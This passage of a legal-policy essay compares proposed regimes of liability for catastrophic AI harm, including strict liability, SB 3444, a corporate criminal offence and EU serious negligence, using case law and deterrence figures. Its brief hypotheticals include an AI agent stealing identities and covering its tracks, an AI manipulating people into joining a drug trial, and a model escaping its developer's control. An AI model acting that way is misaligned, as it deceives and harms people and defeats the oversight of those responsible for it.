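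Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, property damage above $1 billion, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill adds up harm from all of a developer's models over 12 months, so 100 separate deaths in that period would meet the first threshold. The developer could not argue in its defense that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

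The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) compares frontier AI to blasting and toxic chemicals, which remain dangerous even with safeguards in place. It also argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only the developer has access to the evidence. It objects to contracts in which developers shift liability to smaller companies that cannot test or fix the model, and the bill would void such contracts.

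The point about evidence is somewhat overstated. Plaintiffs can obtain internal documents once they sue, and the Raine family has already made detailed allegations about OpenAI's testing schedule. But strict liability would save victims years of argument about what those documents prove.

The liability bill has a drafting problem because it applies to harm "caused by" a frontier model and, unlike the shield bill (SB 3444), does not mention harm that a model materially enables. The Institute clearly means to cover misuse, since its summary gives the example of a model that helps develop a bioweapon. But a defendant would argue that a terrorist caused the deaths.

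### Weil's case for strict liability

American courts already impose strict liability for activities they call abnormally dangerous. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues that these should include developing frontier AI, as well as blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. If the tiger bites off a neighbour's hand, the owner must pay, however strong the cage was. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* similarly compares advanced AI to nuclear waste.

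Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have been enough. Weil likewise expects courts to ask whether an AI company followed the standard safety practices, but not whether it should have released the model at all. Those practices may not be good enough, since nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe.

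Ramakrishnan disagrees with Weil. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. A court could likewise find that releasing a model was careless in itself. This answers Weil's argument in principle but may not help much in practice, because a powerful model is not so harmful that no one should use it. Most people use it for ordinary work, and a jury would have to weigh the benefits of that work against a small chance of disaster.

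The usual legal test is a bigger obstacle for Weil. Under the American Law Institute's current summary of the law, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it is uncommon and creates a highly significant risk "even when reasonable care is exercised by all actors". The risk of a terrorist misusing a model may not count, because the terrorist is not exercising reasonable care. Courts have refused to treat gun sales as abnormally dangerous on similar grounds, since the danger lies in how people misuse the guns. Weil's theory therefore fits a model that escapes its developer's control better than one that does what an attacker asks. A legislature could avoid the obstacle by declaring the activity abnormally dangerous, as the Institute's bill does.

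Weil has also helped design a narrower rule, Rhode Island's SB 358. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals people's identities and covers its tracks. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if the same conduct by a human would be a civil wrong and neither the user nor anyone who modified the system intended or could have foreseen it. The bill would not make a developer strictly liable for a user's deliberate attack.

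### Benefits that developers do not capture

Strict liability makes a company pay for all the harm it causes, even though the company captures only part of the benefit it creates. Ramakrishnan imagines a model so good at teaching programming that a novice learns from it how to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. A developer that had to pay for every such theft might make the model a worse teacher for everyone.

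Weil replies that governments can subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would work, because even a heavily subsidised developer would save money by making the model refuse any request that might lead to a lawsuit. Only a subsidy for particular answers would offset that saving, and no agency could run one.

The objection is much weaker against the Institute's bill, which would apply only after a catastrophe. A developer would have little reason to stop its model teaching programming if it had to pay only when 100 people died. The developer might make the model refuse legitimate questions about dangerous viruses, which would slow some researchers down. That seems acceptable in exchange for fewer biological attacks, though a model that refused most questions about infectious disease would be a real loss.

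### Slabe's offence

*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes a new crime for companies, in response to the Hugging Face breach, which existing offences fit poorly. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by the legislature, and that the defendant developed the system and deployed it, even if only internally. The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

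Slabe describes this as essentially a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed. A trial would examine the company's safeguards in public, and a convicted company might have to withdraw the model or build a compliance programme under supervision.

Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, has suggested the simpler change of treating a company's AI as if it were an employee. Slabe objects that the company would be guilty no matter how good its safeguards were, and that courts would still have to attribute a state of mind to software. Slabe's offence avoids both problems because it depends only on harm and precautions.

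| | SB 3444 | Future of Life Institute | Slabe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Shields developers from liability | Makes developers pay | Makes companies criminally liable |
| Minimum number of deaths | 100 deaths or serious injuries | 100 | For the legislature to set |
| Required state of mind | Intent or recklessness | None | None |
| Effect of good precautions | The developer must publish and follow a protocol to keep the shield | None | Acquittal, if the company proves them |
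| Internal use | Unclear, because the conditions refer to release | Covered | Covered |

Slabe is not entirely clear on whether it covers attacks by users. The first element requires AI conduct that "caused harm", but the defence also refers to a system "materially assisting or encouraging" harm. The first element would need to include that wording to cover a biological attack reliably.

### Where the offence comes from

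Slabe cites two American cases about company officers. One is *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich ran a company that repackaged other manufacturers' drugs under its own label, and some of its shipments were mislabelled or below strength. The jury convicted Dotterweich but could not agree on whether to convict the company. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. The majority thought it fairer to put the risk on someone "standing in responsible relation to a public danger" than on customers who could not protect themselves.

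John Park, the defendant in *United States v. Park* (1975), was president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in a company warehouse in Baltimore and warned him, but the problem persisted. Park said he had relied on his subordinates to fix it. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction and $250 fine, partly because a similar problem in Philadelphia had already shown him that he could not rely on them. Officers could still defend themselves by showing they had been powerless to prevent the violation.

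These cases differ from Slabe's proposal in ways that weaken their support for it. Both defendants were individuals facing minor penalties. In *Park*, the officer had only to produce some evidence that he was powerless, and prosecutors then had to disprove it beyond a reasonable doubt. Slabe would make the company prove its defence. Congress could probably do this, because in *Patterson v. New York* (1977) the Supreme Court let states require defendants to prove a defence that doesn't negate an element of the crime. Slabe's other American example, the offence behind TD Bank's 2024 guilty plea over its money-laundering controls, requires a willful failure, so it is even less like a crime that requires no knowledge.

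*R v Sault Ste. Marie* (1978), a Canadian pollution case, is a much closer match. The Ontario city had hired a company to dispose of its rubbish, and the company's dump polluted a creek and a river. The Supreme Court of Canada had to decide what prosecutors must prove when a pollution statute does not mention a mental state. Justice Dickson rejected both traditional answers. He thought that requiring proof of a guilty mind would make regulation too hard to enforce, and that convicting people who had done nothing wrong would be unjust.

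Dickson created a middle category in which prosecutors must prove the pollution, but the defendant can avoid conviction by proving, on the balance of probabilities, that it took all reasonable care or reasonably believed in facts that would have made its conduct innocent. Canadian courts confusingly call this "strict liability" and use "absolute liability" for offences with no such defence. Dickson put the burden on the defendant because it usually has the evidence. He also doubted that absolute liability makes people more careful, since someone already taking every reasonable precaution has little reason to do more if the extra care won't be a defence.

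Slabe's direct model is section 199 of Britain's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Under that section, a large organisation is guilty if an employee or other associate commits fraud intending to benefit it, unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Parliament had already created similar offences for bribery and for helping people evade tax. All of these offences require that a person first commit a crime. Slabe drops that requirement, so a company could be guilty even if nobody had a guilty mind. This is a larger change than adapting the British offence might suggest, and it makes the defence of reasonable precautions essential.

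### "Serious negligence" in European law

The European Union's Environmental Crime Directive of 2024 requires member states to punish a long list of environmental offences when they are intentional, and most of them also when they are committed with "at least serious negligence". If an offence causes a death, the maximum prison sentence must be at least five years when the offender was seriously negligent and at least ten when the offence was intentional.

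The directive leaves the meaning of "serious negligence" largely to national law. In *Intertanko* (2008), a case about pollution from ships, the EU's Court of Justice described it as an obvious breach of a duty of care that the person could and should have met, given their knowledge and abilities. This is close to the Model Penal Code's definition of negligence. The court's definition would be stricter for a large AI company than for a student who shares a modified model, since the company knows more and can do more.

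The directive's offences also require unlawful conduct, which usually means breaking an environmental rule. An AI version would need an equivalent rule for developers, such as a duty to test before release. Prosecutors would also have to prove serious negligence. This protects developers better than Slabe's offence does, but prosecutors would have to reconstruct decisions for which the company holds most of the records.

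### Deterring harms too large to pay for

A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so once the damage exceeds its assets, a larger catastrophe costs it nothing extra. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence handles this problem better than strict liability, because a careful company may avoid paying at all. In his example, a developer worth $5 billion has a model that could do $200 billion of damage, and it can choose among three safety programmes.

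| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected damage | Expected loss to the company if it must pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive programme would be best for society. Under strict liability, however, the basic programme is cheapest for the company, at a total of $60 million, compared with $75 million for the advanced programme and $205 million for the comprehensive one.

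Under negligence, if a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the company will choose it, because it then pays only that programme's $50 million cost. But if the court would accept only the comprehensive programme, the company again does best by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy. In this example, negligence improves on strict liability but doesn't produce the safest choice.

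Weil accepts that ordinary damages fail for such harms and proposes punitive damages for near misses. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The company would pay for their injuries and also for the risk that a similar system might have done something far worse. This works only if near misses are common. By Weil's reckoning, if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deter harms up to 1,000 times larger than a company could insure against. With only 10, that limit falls to 10 times. Very few near misses may precede a biological attack, so the proposal may work less well for that kind of harm.

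A criminal fine is subject to the same limit, but a court order to withdraw a hosted model is not. This gives Slabe's offence an advantage, provided that prosecutors can act after a small incident. That advantage would largely disappear if the legislature set the threshold at 100 deaths, as in the two bills. SB 3444 deters least because, for the largest harms, it replaces the threat of ordinary damages with only published documents.

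### Paying the victims

The Institute's bill would help victims most. They would not have to prove carelessness, and they could collect the full amount from any covered developer that contributed to the model. But the bill does not require developers to carry insurance, so a large enough catastrophe would leave many people unpaid. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, has suggested compulsory insurance, which would also push insurers to estimate the risks. American nuclear companies already contribute to shared insurance pools. According to PPC Land, the pools paid about $71 million after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

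Under negligence, victims must also prove that the developer's carelessness caused their harm. If the developer skipped a safety test, victims must show that the test would have led it to withhold or change the model. Weil considers this a serious obstacle because nobody can trace the cause of a failure through a model's inner workings. Ramakrishnan answers that judges often relax the requirement when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), the court let the judge infer that an overdose of a prescription drug had caused a patient's illness, because the risk of that kind of harm was what made the overdose negligent. That reasoning would help the victims of a biological attack if the developer had skipped its biology tests, although they would still have to show that the attacker used the developer's model.

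The offence Slabe proposes is not designed to compensate anyone. Slabe objects to strict liability only in criminal law and is sympathetic to it in civil suits where compensation is the goal. A legislature could therefore adopt the Institute's bill for damages and Slabe's offence for punishment.

### Developers who were careful

A developer that did everything right could still go bankrupt under the Institute's bill. Defenders of strict liability would reply that paying damages is not a punishment. Somebody has to bear the loss, and the company that chose to take the risk deserves less sympathy than the people it harmed. This reply is a persuasive argument for compensation, but it would not justify a conviction, which is a public judgment that the company did wrong.

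Slabe's proposal protects careful companies in principle, but Slabe is too optimistic in writing that a responsible laboratory "would have little to worry about". A jury that has just heard how hundreds of people died may find almost any precaution inadequate, and no settled standard defines which precautions are enough. A statute could reduce the problem by listing the tests and safeguards that count as reasonable, as long as a regulator kept the list up to date.

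One clear benefit of reversing the burden of proof is that missing records would hurt the developer. A developer that never tested its model would have nothing to show the jury.

### Published weights

Under a special clause in the Institute's bill, a developer that publishes a model's weights is strictly liable for "all reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm" from the model, or from any model derived from it, within five years of release. Read alone, this clause is more lenient than the general rule, which has no foreseeability test and no five-year limit. A developer could then reduce its liability by publishing its weights, which is surely not what the Institute wants. A court might instead read the clause as an addition to the general rule, but then the five-year limit would have very little effect.

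The bill also exempts people who are not frontier developers. If a hobbyist removes a published model's safeguards and an attacker uses the result, the bill holds the original developer liable rather than the hobbyist, although victims could still sue the hobbyist for negligence. This gives developers a strong reason to keep their most dangerous models private. It may also be unfair to the original developer when the modification was unusually skilled or expensive.

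Ramakrishnan warns that a strict rule ignores the benefits of published models. If many models can already hack, one more may help defenders find flaws more than it helps attackers. This argument is much stronger for hacking than for biology, because a company can patch its software within days, but nobody can protect a population from a new virus that quickly.

Under Slabe's offence, the trial of an open-weight developer would mostly be about the decision to publish the model. The company could still defend itself by showing that it had tested the model thoroughly, removed dangerous material from the training data, or first released the model to a small group, but it could not point to monitoring or blocked accounts. SB 3444 requires less of open-weight developers than of others, because a developer's protocol must describe monitoring only if the developer deploys the model itself.

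### The invented developer after a catastrophe

Suppose the hypothetical developer's model exceeded the size thresholds, the attack killed 200 people, and the developer had published and followed a safety protocol.

| Rule | What matters | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Whether publishing the weights was unreasonable | Probably liable, if the court allows suits over misuse |
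| SB 1047 | Whether the developer took reasonable care | Could owe a civil penalty to the state |
| SB 3444 | Whether it recklessly caused the attack | Uncertain |
| The Institute's bill | Whether the model caused the attack | Liable, if "caused" includes helping the attacker |
| Slabe's offence | Whether it can prove reasonable precautions | Probably guilty |
| An AI version of the EU standard | Whether it broke a rule through serious negligence | Could be guilty |

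The biology results are the main evidence in every row except the one for the Institute's bill. A developer that published the weights knowing its model gave novices substantial help would find it hard to persuade a jury that this was reasonable. A sincere belief that the model fell below the legal threshold would help the developer most under SB 3444, since recklessness depends on what the developer actually believed.

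If courts followed the Canadian approach, a developer's defence under Slabe's offence would depend on why it was mistaken about the threshold. A developer that mismeasured its model despite careful testing could rely on a reasonable mistake of fact, but only if publishing would have been reasonable had the score been as low as it believed. A developer that misread the statute would not have this defence, because in *Molis v. The Queen* (1980) the Canadian court refused to extend it to people who had tried diligently to find out what the law was. Neither mistake would be a defence under the Institute's bill.

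If the attack had instead killed 60 people, injured few others and done little damage, neither bill would apply. The families would have to sue for negligence, and the developer could not rely on its protocol for immunity.
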